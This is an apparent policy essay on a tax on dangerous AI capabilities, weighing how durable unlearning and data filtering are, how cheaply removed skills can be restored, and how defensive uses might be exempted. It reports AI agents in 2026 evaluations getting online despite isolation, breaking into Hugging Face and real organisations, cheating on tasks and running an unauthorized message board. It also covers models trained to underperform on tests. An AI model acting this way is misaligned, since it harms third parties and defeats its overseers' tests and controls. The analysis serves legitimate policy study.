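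Both audits tested the removal of facts. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as coding, because no one can split a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others. The evidence on removal is therefore much weaker for cybersecurity, where skill matters more than facts, than for biology.

### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether filtering the training data lasts longer than adding safeguards afterwards. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with dangerous biology filtered out of the data for some, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The longest attempts ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training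 as models with safeguards added afterwards.

The filtered models also held up better when the researchers trained both kinds of model further on general text with no dangerous biology in it. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't change. The comparison models relied on circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, and this safeguard quickly stopped working. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

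EleutherAI's researchers doubt that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour. Anyone able to run that many steps could afford to run more. The researchers think good training text is the more likely obstacle, as the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But only whoever goes first would face that obstacle, since other people could copy the text.

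The experiment has limits. These models are well behind the best open models of their size. The researchers used test questions to measure knowledge and did not test the ability to make a weapon. Another attacker might also have found a way to restore the knowledge with fewer resources.

Shilov and colleagues compared restoration costs for four methods on their small Wikipedia model. They counted how much biology text it took to make each model as good at biology as one that had read everything. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, which gives a sense of scale:

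| Method of removal | Biology text needed to restore it | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Confining biology to one part and deleting it | 92 million tokens | 67% |

Restoring the strictly filtered model was thus closer to teaching the subject from the beginning, while the unlearned model needed only a reminder.

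The advantage of filtering was smaller in some experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical words and phrases within them. In the largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after the best word-level filter.

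The unlearned model started out worse at medicine than any of the filtered models, but its medical ability was the easiest to restore. A tax based on the starting score would have given the largest reduction to the least durable removal.

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" from word filtering, meaning that the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. These figures measure how little medicine the models had learned, not how much training it would take to restore the capability. A model thousands of times behind can still catch up quickly, because it can already process language and needs to learn only the missing subject.

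Their results also suggest that removal gets less durable as models grow. Larger models needed less retraining to regain the capability, relative to the computing power spent on their original training, and the decline was steeper for unlearning than for filtering. If this trend holds for frontier models, which are far larger than any of these, the small-model figures overstate how durable removal is.

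### Unlearning that lasts longer

Researchers have tried to build unlearning methods that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a safeguard that held after hundreds of retraining steps. According to EleutherAI, the safeguard resisted retraining poorly in later tests and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

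Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that judging a model by its answers isn't enough to tell whether a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on both English and Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

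A fresh network trained to imitate the English-only model didn't have this advantage and learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues found that if a developer applies unlearning first and then distils the result into a fresh network, most of the hidden knowledge doesn't transfer.

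Training a fresh network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's parameters and repairing them by distillation. In small models trained on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 4.88 percent. Some rival methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair training, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

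Later methods are more durable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) first used a standard unlearning method to reduce Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. Three passes of retraining brought it back to 51 percent. In a test that varied the number of retraining examples, 60 raised it to 63 percent, close to the 65.5 percent that WMDP's creators had measured before any unlearning. With the paper's new method, accuracy after 60 examples was 36 percent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports lower accuracy after retraining, in both biology and cybersecurity, with general knowledge intact. It found that an earlier remedy helped only sometimes.

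Making a removal durable can make a model much less useful. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares six methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method that scored best on forgetting also resisted recovery well, but it halved the model's reasoning score. None of the six methods did well on all three measures.

A tax based on capability scores would favor shallow unlearning over durable removal. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, and cutting its pathogen score to 5 would save the developer $60 million in tax. Shallow unlearning might cost $1 million, leaving the developer $59 million better off. A durable method at 60 to 80 percent of the cost of retraining would cost $60 million to $80 million, so the developer would at best break even.

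Filtering data before training is much cheaper, since EleutherAI's filter added less than 1 percent to the computing cost. A legislature would therefore make durable removal more affordable by announcing the tax well before developers train their next models. Most of the cheap ways to remove a capability from an existing model don't last.

### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained to predict DNA much as a language model predicts words. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

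Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion held in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. One part of the missing ability returned after 0.72 hours of retraining on one H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, and another partly returned after 28.9 hours. At $4 an hour, those runs would cost about $3 and $116. The second ability was still weak in absolute terms, but it approached that of a protein model whose developers had excluded nothing. Wei and colleagues also found traces of the excluded knowledge in Evo 2 before any retraining, so leaving out the data had not completely kept that knowledge out of the model.

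The exclusion worked better when the retraining data covered only more distant relatives of a virus. The model then improved a little in one case and not noticeably in another.

EleutherAI used a similar amount of computing to try to restore the knowledge filtered out of its language models, and found it much harder. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the kind of knowledge removed may explain the gap. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. Related organisms, however, share much of their biology, so a model can learn much of what it needs about an excluded group from data on the others.

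### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this retraining requires access to the model's parameters. The developer of an open-weight model gives that access to everyone and can't take it back. Restoration also only has to happen once. If someone spends $200,000 restoring a skill and posts the resulting model online, others can download it instead of repeating the work.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers only send it requests. They can't retrain it unless the provider sells that service. Even then, the provider can inspect the training data and refuse to train on it. The same shallow unlearning therefore gives more protection in a hosted model than in an open-weight one.

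Unlearning still doesn't remove the capability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes prompts that draw out supposedly forgotten information without retraining. Providers can add classifiers to block such prompts, but Rathi and Radford say that simple tricks defeat the classifiers too. Anyone who stole the parameters could treat the model as an open-weight one.

The provider can restore the skill more easily than anyone else, because it has the data and the engineers and may have kept the original model. It could pass the tax office's test in January and retrain the model in February, perhaps restoring the skill by accident, since ordinary updates can undo some safeguards. A skill can also return with the next version. Anthropic's Opus models, for example, got much better at exploits despite having no cyber practice. A tax reduction for a hosted model would have to depend on the model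 staying as it was when tested, with a new test after each substantial update.

### Can a search tool or a second model fill the gap?

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still answer questions that require it if it can look up the information. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and its filtered models answered them well when given the summary in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

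This is less alarming than it sounds because the answer was in the text. As EleutherAI points out, a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model. A model would add more if it could find 50 papers, identify which ones conflict and turn them into a plan, but the experiment didn't test this.

Supplied text may not replace everything that filtering removes. Rathi and Radford's word-filtered models used medical terms, but almost never correctly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Such a model would probably struggle with a specialist paper. But the filtering covered all of medicine, whereas a developer trying to limit the dual-use penalty would remove a much narrower subject and leave the background needed to understand the paper.

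None of these experiments paired a filtered model with a second model that had the missing knowledge. Such a pairing seems likely to work at least for facts, since text from another model is no different from text from a paper. Someone could take the virology from a weaker open-weight model and the planning from a stronger filtered one. The protection from removal would then depend on every other model the person could reach, and the taxed developer controls only its own.

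The same weakness could help legitimate users. EleutherAI suggests that a provider could train a hosted model without the dangerous material, then let trusted users connect the model to a library of that material. A vaccine laboratory would regain some of the missing knowledge, while the public version would still lack it. The laboratory might not regain all of it, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns a subject less well when the material comes after its main training.

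### What a tax authority would need to see

A tax authority would have to know how hard it is to restore a removed capability before it could lower the tax on the safer model. It would need to pay skilled people to try, and record how much data, computing and expert time they needed to return the model's capability score to its original level.

Suppose C is that cost, and A is the cheapest other way to fill the gap, such as a search tool or a second model. Let B be a cost that the legislature thinks would put off most people who want the skill. One possible rule is:

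Reduction = r × (m₀ − m₁) × (the smaller of C and A) / B, with the last fraction never more than 1

Here r is the charge per point, and m₀ and m₁ are the scores before and after removal. For the fall in score from 20 to 5, the full reduction is $60 million. If B is $1 million and testers can undo the removal for $1,000, the developer gets a reduction of $60,000, which wouldn't pay for even the shallow unlearning. If undoing it costs $200,000 and nothing cheaper provides the same help, the reduction is $12 million. If a $100 search service provides that help, the reduction is only $6,000, however durable the removal is.

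The rule is crude. A barrier of $1 million wouldn't deter a government weapons programme, while $50 might be enough to deter a bored teenager. C should arguably count for less for an open-weight model, because once one person has paid to restore the capability, others can use the restored model without paying again. But even a rough estimate of C would distinguish the unlearned models in these experiments from most of the filtered ones, and their scores alone can't.

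Deeb and Roger argue that the number of retraining steps needed to restore a capability doesn't, on its own, show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone, because any model can learn a subject eventually. The useful comparison is with a similar model that never had the knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model needed 14 percent as much text as the strictly filtered one. A figure near 100 percent would be good evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

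*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a formal measure of how hard it is to restore forgotten knowledge. The measure is defined over endless retraining, so the researchers estimate it by stopping after a fixed number of steps, and more steps give a better estimate. They also prove an upper limit on the measure, but the proof assumes a much simpler learning problem than training a language model, so writing that limit into tax law would be risky.

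The developer of a safeguard shouldn't be the one who tests it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, cites a finding that developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred. The *TamperBench* researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, and safeguards added after the main training mostly failed. Differences in effort probably explain some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results, since Deeb and Roger broke one such safeguard by trying many more training settings.

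Outside testers can also miss cheaper ways to restore a skill. If they need $200,000 to restore it, the true cost is at most $200,000, and someone may find a way to do it for $2,000 the following year. A tax reduction should therefore expire after about a year unless the removal passes a new test. That works for a hosted model, but an open-weight developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and the authority would have to decide whether to charge the developer for those copies.

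The tests would themselves be dangerous, because a tester who succeeds has a model with the unwanted skill and a set of text that teaches it well. These studies mostly avoided this danger by using stand-ins such as medicine, Korean or WMDP's less hazardous questions. A tax authority could also use stand-ins and accept a less certain answer. To test the real skill, it would need a secure laboratory and a duty to destroy the restored model afterwards.

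## Which responses to the tax would reduce hazard?

Removing a dangerous skill reduces hazard if the removal lasts and attackers can't easily get the skill elsewhere. Withholding the skill from customers reduces hazard less, because the model can still do damage inside the company. Concealing the skill or moving the company abroad doesn't reduce hazard, but either can save as much tax as removal does.

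### The cheapest way to lower the bill

A developer that wants to pay less tax will choose the response that saves the most for the least cost. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how this kind of choice can go wrong, using a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on everything else. Stronger rewards draw more effort away from the unmeasured tasks, and in some cases the employer does best by paying a flat salary.

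A capability tax rewards developers for low scores on tests of dangerous skills. Keeping test systems off the internet, protecting the model from theft and spotting customers who misuse it also reduce hazard, but they don't lower the score. A high tax rate could therefore draw money away from these measures. If the score is a poor guide to hazard, a low rate may be safer than a high one, even when the hazard is very large.

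| Response | Tax saved | Hazard left | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole skill | All of the charge on that skill | Whatever attackers can do with other models, or by restoring the skill | All defensive use, until another model offers the skill |
| Removing only the attacking part | Depends on what the test measures | Whatever the remaining skill offers attackers | Defensive work that needs the attacking part, such as proving that a flaw is serious |
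| Withholding | None under a possession tax, and up to all of it under a deployment or use tax | Accidents in testing, theft, and misuse by staff or approved users | Use by everyone without access |
| Concealment | As much as removal, if nobody finds out | All of it | Little or none |
| Relocation | The difference between the two countries' taxes | All of it | Little, if customers keep their access |

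### Concealment and relocation

The developer in the earlier example could save $60 million in tax by cutting its pathogen score from 20 to 5. Suppose lasting removal would cost $20 million in retraining and $3 million in lost profit. The developer would then be $37 million better off. Training the model to do badly on the test while keeping the skill might cost only $1 million, which would leave the developer $59 million better off if nobody finds out.

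Let q be the chance that the tax office does find out, and F the fine it adds to the unpaid $60 million. The developer then does better by removing the skill when

q × ($60 million + F) > $22 million

If the office catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than $160 million. If it catches half, it doesn't need a fine, because a cheat would pay back $30 million on average.

Catching half would be hard because a developer can get a low score by testing the model with little effort, which is less blatant than training it to fail. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the hacking tasks a model could handle by how long they would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. A tax proportional to that measure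 would more than triple with the larger budget, although the model hadn't changed.

A developer that chose a smaller computing budget for testing its model could say it did so to save money, and that might be true. The tax office would therefore have to set the budget itself, along with the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets.

Concealing a capability can increase hazard, because people take fewer precautions with a model they think is weak. Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and Anthropic gave it looser safeguards than its public Mythos-class model. If a model had this skill but didn't show it in tests, looser safeguards would give attackers access to the skill.

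Relocation also leaves the model as dangerous as it was. Faivre and Cen warn that even taxes on data centres' electricity or water could lead AI companies to move computing offshore to the cheapest jurisdiction. If a developer moves its training abroad but keeps selling to the same customers, the home country still faces the hazard but loses the tax revenue. Its officials may also lose their power to test the model.

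A tax on only the leading companies could have a similar effect even if no company moved. Calero argues that limits on computing hold back the leaders and let the companies behind them catch up, which makes some risks worse.

### Models that customers never use

A developer can lower its tax under a deployment tax by keeping a dangerous model in-house. Two sets of accidents in 2026 suggest how much hazard can remain when a developer does this.

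In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. The model had fewer safeguards than a public one because the tests were meant to measure what it could do. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and looked for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

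Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

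A deployment tax would have charged OpenAI nothing for its research model. It would have charged Anthropic for Opus 4.7, which was on general sale and caused the most serious of the three breaches. But Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, which would make the version customers could use safer, at least in this respect, than the version it was testing. If the tax gave a discount for good safeguards, Anthropic could have earned it without making the tests any safer.

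A possession tax would have covered all of these models, but it might not have prevented the break-ins. If a research model is worth more to its developer than the tax, the developer pays and the accident happens anyway. But the tax could reduce the number of such models, since a company might not train one for a minor experiment if it would owe $40 million for having it.

Partial removal might have helped more in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws, so a model worse at finding and exploiting new flaws might not have got as far. Anthropic's models relied on basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. One of them, Opus 4.7, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, even though Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber skills during training.

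A bigger problem for the tax is that it would require more tests like these. Officials would want scores with the safeguards off, and a discount for removing a capability would require paying skilled people to try to restore it. Finding the upper limit of a model's ability also requires giving it tasks it may not be able to do. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board they had set up without permission. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they were stuck.

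Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether an agent had solved a task in the intended way, and most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. A tax on the score would therefore be partly a tax on skill at cheating. Taxing that skill isn't entirely unreasonable, given what the cheating involved, but a legislature would think it was taxing something else.

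Withholding a model is still useful because it keeps the skill away from nearly all criminals. It also preserves much of the benefit if the developer gives defenders access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The remaining hazard comes from accidents, thieves and the few people with access. Calero notes that the longer companies stay at a dangerous level of capability, the more opportunity thieves have to steal a model.

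A legislature could reflect this by splitting the charge. A pathogen score of 20, taxed at $4 million a point, costs $80 million. If a fifth of that were due when the model existed and the rest when customers could use the skill, a developer that withheld the skill would still owe $16 million. The right split depends on how much of the hazard remains when the skill is withheld, which nobody has measured.

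### How long removal makes a difference

Removing a skill from one model reduces hazard only until attackers can get the same skill from another. For a hosted model, the most likely substitute is an open-weight model that gains the skill some months later.

Suppose a new model would add $10 million of hazard and $14 million of defensive benefit a month, beyond what existing models provide. After five months, an equally capable open-weight model arrives, and attackers and defenders can both use that instead. Removing the whole skill from the new model prevents 5 × $10 million = $50 million of hazard but loses 5 × $14 million = $70 million of benefit, so people are worse off by $20 million.

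Removing only the attacking skill might avert 40 units of harm and forfeit 15 units of benefit, leaving people 25 units better off. The nearest real example is Opus 5, which is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them, though nobody knows whether its numbers would be similar.

In general, if removal averts a units of hazard a month and forfeits b units of benefit, and the open-weight model arrives after L months, the gain is

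L × (a − b)

The lag multiplies both sides, so it changes the size of the gain but not whether there is one:

| Months before an open-weight equivalent | Gain from removing the whole skill | Gain from removing the attacking part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 − 56 = −16 | 32 − 12 = 20 |
| 5 | 50 − 70 = −20 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| 7 | 70 − 98 = −28 | 56 − 21 = 35 |

In this example, partial removal becomes more worthwhile when open-weight models are further behind, but full removal gets worse because defenders also have to wait longer. If removal has a one-off cost, the length of the lag can determine whether it is worthwhile. At a cost of 22 units, partial removal would be worth doing with a lag of five months but not with a lag of four.

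### How far behind are open-weight models?

In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months, according to recent estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks that each required a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

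*Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate from October 2026. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research's figure was 5.7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January.

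These estimates may be too low for the strongest models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

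AISI also warns against generalizing from its cyber tests to other capabilities, so the five-month lag in the example shouldn't be applied to biology. The lag there might be much longer if the knowledge comes from data that few people have.

An attacker who settles for an open-weight model can already save money. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which is closed, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. A tax on each use of Opus would widen the price difference.

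### What the simple example leaves out

AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can fix things before everyone else gets similar skills. Full removal wastes this time. Suppose defenders with the new model would fix enough flaws in five months to reduce the hazard from the later open-weight model from 10 units a month to 8. Without the skill, they would start the sixth month unprepared, which would add 24 units of hazard over the following year. If the 14 units of monthly benefit count only immediate protection, full removal would leave people 44 units worse off instead of 20.

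One argument for full removal is that the first weeks after a release may be the most dangerous. If the new model added 30 units of hazard in its first month and 10 in each of the next four, full removal would avert 70 units and break even. But the open-weight model might cause the same first-month surge when it arrives, in which case removal would only have delayed it. The delay would still help if defenders could use the time to prepare with older tools.

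The defensive benefit could also be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them in an update. A frontier model that finds more flaws leads to more published fixes, which attackers with open-weight models can also study, so defenders benefit fully only if updates reach users quickly.

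But defenders can use the open-weight model too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

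The example also treats the lag as fixed, although removal might lengthen it. If open-weight developers learn partly by studying or copying the best closed models, they may take longer to reproduce a skill those models lack. If the lag grew from five months to eight, the gain from partial removal would rise from 25 units to 40, but the loss from full removal would also rise, from 20 units to 32, because defenders would wait longer.

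### Sugar and OxyContin

In 2018 the UK introduced a levy on soft drinks that works much as supporters of a capability tax would hope. Companies pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. They pay 19.4p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 25.9p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more.

Many drinks companies changed their recipes instead of paying the levy. Sugar in drinks covered by the levy fell by 46 percent, according to the Treasury and HMRC. Food Ingredients First, a trade publication, reports that between 2015 and 2019 companies cut the sugar in about 65 percent of the drinks that would have been liable, bringing them below the threshold. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the levy cut consumption by 18 calories per person a day, with nearly 80 percent of the reduction coming from new recipes and the rest from people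 switching to other drinks.

New drink recipes worked because sugar itself causes the harm. When a company halves the sugar in a drink, the reduction holds wherever someone drinks it, unlike the removal of an AI capability that can be restored for $3 of computing. Most people also kept buying the new versions because they still got the cold fizzy drink they wanted.

The levy is also good evidence of what tiers do. Cutting a drink from 5 grams to 4.9 saves its maker 19.4p a litre, but cutting it further to 2 grams saves nothing more. Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams rose from 2 percent of the litres people bought before the levy to 10 percent afterwards.

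A capability tax with tiers would probably have the same result. Suppose developers owe nothing for a score below 50 and $50 million for a score of 50 or more. A developer whose model scores 52 can save $50 million by lowering the score three points, but a developer whose model scores 49 saves nothing by lowering it further. The market would fill with models scoring just below 50. That would be fine if the danger began at 50, but a difference of a few points could be within the test's error. Under a charge per point, developers would save the same amount for each point they removed.

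One remedy is to lower the threshold, as the UK government is doing with its sugar levy. Companies have until 1 January 2028 to adjust to the new threshold of 4.5 grams, and the levy will also cover milk-based drinks with added sugar. IFS expects the two reforms together to cut only 0.3 calories per person a day, and thinks another round of small recipe changes could reduce sugar consumption less than if companies left the drinks alone. Higher prices on unchanged drinks would push some buyers towards drinks with much less sugar, but a small recipe change avoids the tax, so prices don't rise and buyers have no reason to switch. Where prices do rise, the most sugary soft drinks become relatively cheaper, since their tax stays the same.

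Soft drink companies complained that the government was changing the rules after they had done what it wanted. AI developers would have a similar complaint if they had designed a model to score 49 and the threshold then fell to 45. Retraining a model costs a lot more than changing a recipe, and if developers expect the threshold to fall again, they may not bother to get under it.

OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, is a less encouraging precedent, although no tax was involved. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with one that was harder to crush, and therefore harder to snort or inject. Patients who swallowed it whole could use it as before. The change was similar to removing a dangerous capability from an AI model while keeping its beneficial uses, but some people who had misused the old pill moved to heroin.

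Whether a change like this reduces harm depends on how many people switch and how dangerous the substitute is. Suppose 100 people misuse a pill, each facing one unit of harm, and a substitute would expose each of them to three. If a new pill leads 20 of them to switch to the substitute and 80 to stop, total harm falls from 100 units to 60. If 50 switch and 50 stop, it rises to 150. Total harm from misuse increases once more than a third of them switch, however well the new pill serves patients.

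AI misuse seems closer to OxyContin misuse than to soft drink consumption. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network wants the skill the developer has removed, so a model that is otherwise just as good won't satisfy them. Some casual misusers would probably give up, but a serious attacker has a strong reason to look for another model.

An attacker who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one could become more or less dangerous. The open-weight model is usually weaker, which makes it less dangerous. But the developer of a hosted model can watch for attacks, block them and ban the attacker, and nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. As the lag between open-weight and hosted models shortens, the open-weight model's weakness protects people less, while the lack of monitoring matters as much as before. If the open-weight model is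 only four months behind, an attacker who leaves a well-monitored hosted model for it may become more dangerous.

### The case for the incentive

Most of this counts against taxing the skills of today's models. The case for the tax is stronger over a longer period, because the tax would affect which skills developers build and how much they spend on learning to remove them.

A tax could make it unprofitable to train a model in exploitation. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 5, which had no cyber practice, scored 36 points lower than Mythos 5 on working exploits. If that practice accounted for the whole difference, cost $10 million and brought in $40 million in extra sales, the developer would make $30 million from it without a tax. With a tax of $1 million a point, the developer would owe $36 million and lose $6 million overall. It would therefore leave the practice out, and nobody would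 have to remove the skill later or check that it had stayed removed.

This works only for skills that need special training. Much of a model's cyber skill comes from general programming ability, as Opus 5's improvement over earlier models suggests. A developer can't avoid the tax on that part without making the model worse at programming, so it has an incentive to pay, conceal the skill or leave.

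The tax would also create a market for better removal methods. If ten developers could each save $60 million in tax by removing the same skill, and a new method did the job for $10 million each, the method would be worth $500 million to them in total. Few people have a commercial reason to develop one today, and most existing methods either are easy to undo or degrade the rest of the model. Soft drink makers already had sweeteners when the levy came in, but AI developers don't yet have a good equivalent, which is a reason to start with a low rate.

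But if the tax depended only on the score, a developer could spend the same $500 million on better concealment. The incentive helps only if the discount depends on how hard the removed skill is to restore. Measuring that requires good testers, and the tax revenue could pay for them. Faivre and Cen count this among the main reasons to tax AI, since governments struggle to compete with private companies for experts and much oversight work is underfunded.

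But a capability tax raises less as it succeeds. A developer that removes a skill to save $60 million in tax reduces government revenue by the same amount, while the government still has to retest its models every year. The same is true of the soft drinks levy. Food Ingredients First reports that, by the industry's count, 89 percent of drinks are now below the threshold and therefore untaxed. A tax office that relied on the capability tax to pay its testers would run short of money just when most developers were claiming that they no longer owed anything.

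## Can defensive uses be exempted without also exempting misuse?

A government could exempt much defensive use from a capability tax, but the exemption would also cover some misuse, because defenders and attackers can make identical requests of a model. An exemption that only lowers the price would help attackers little, since price rarely decides whether a serious attack goes ahead. It would help them much more if it also gave them access to a model with fewer safeguards.

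### Four ways to write an exemption

An exemption has to depend on something an official can check. The law could exempt certain users, certain purposes or altered versions of the product. Or it could tax everyone and later refund those who show that their use was defensive.

Exempting the user is the easiest option to run. The tax office approves a hospital's security team once, and the team then pays no tax on anything it does with the model, including work unrelated to defence and misuse by a dishonest member.

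An exemption based on purpose would tax breaking in but not patching, regardless of who is asking. Someone would then have to judge each request, and many requests could serve either purpose. Both a maintainer trying to prove that a flaw is serious and an attacker would ask for a working exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to build safeguards that are both strong and precise enough for such work. A tax office would probably find judging requests even harder, since it sees less of the conversation than the developer does.

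A law could tax direct use of a model but exempt products that give users only a particular output, such as a patch. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from users with direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower when users can receive only such an output. Anthropic's Claude Security product works this way. Mythos scans code that the customer owns, and the customer gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos for an exploit.

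Under a refund, everyone pays the tax and defenders claim it back. The US already treats some alcohol this way. Makers of medicines, flavourings and perfumes pay an excise of $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), then reclaim $12.50 after using the alcohol in a product unsuitable as a beverage.

A refund gives officials the best evidence of the four designs, because they can see what the user did instead of what the user promised. For software, the evidence could be a patch that a maintainer has accepted. But a scan that finds nothing produces no patch, even though it is also defensive work. Only about 12 percent of Anthropic's reports had led to a known patch by November, so a refund per patch would leave most of that work taxed. Refunds would also be slow. A volunteer who paid $125 in tax on a $500 scan in January might not get the money back until autumn.

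### Dividing a charge on the whole model

A tax on use is simple to waive, since each use carries its own charge. A possession or deployment tax falls on the model as a whole, so an exemption has to take the form of a credit to the developer:

Credit = charge × (verified defensive use / all taxed use)

If 30 percent of taxed use is verified defence, a $100 million charge earns a $30 million credit, and the developer pays $70 million.

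"Taxed use" has to mean use of the taxed skill. Suppose a model answers 10 billion queries a year, 100 million of them about security, and 30 million of those come from verified defenders. Defenders then account for 30 percent of security queries but only 0.3 percent of all queries. Basing the credit on all queries would reduce it to $300,000, making the exemption nearly worthless for any general-purpose model.

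The unit the law uses to measure defensive use also matters. Measuring by revenue gives no credit for a free scan for a volunteer's project, while measuring by tokens gives a long, wasteful scan more credit than a short one that finds the same flaw.

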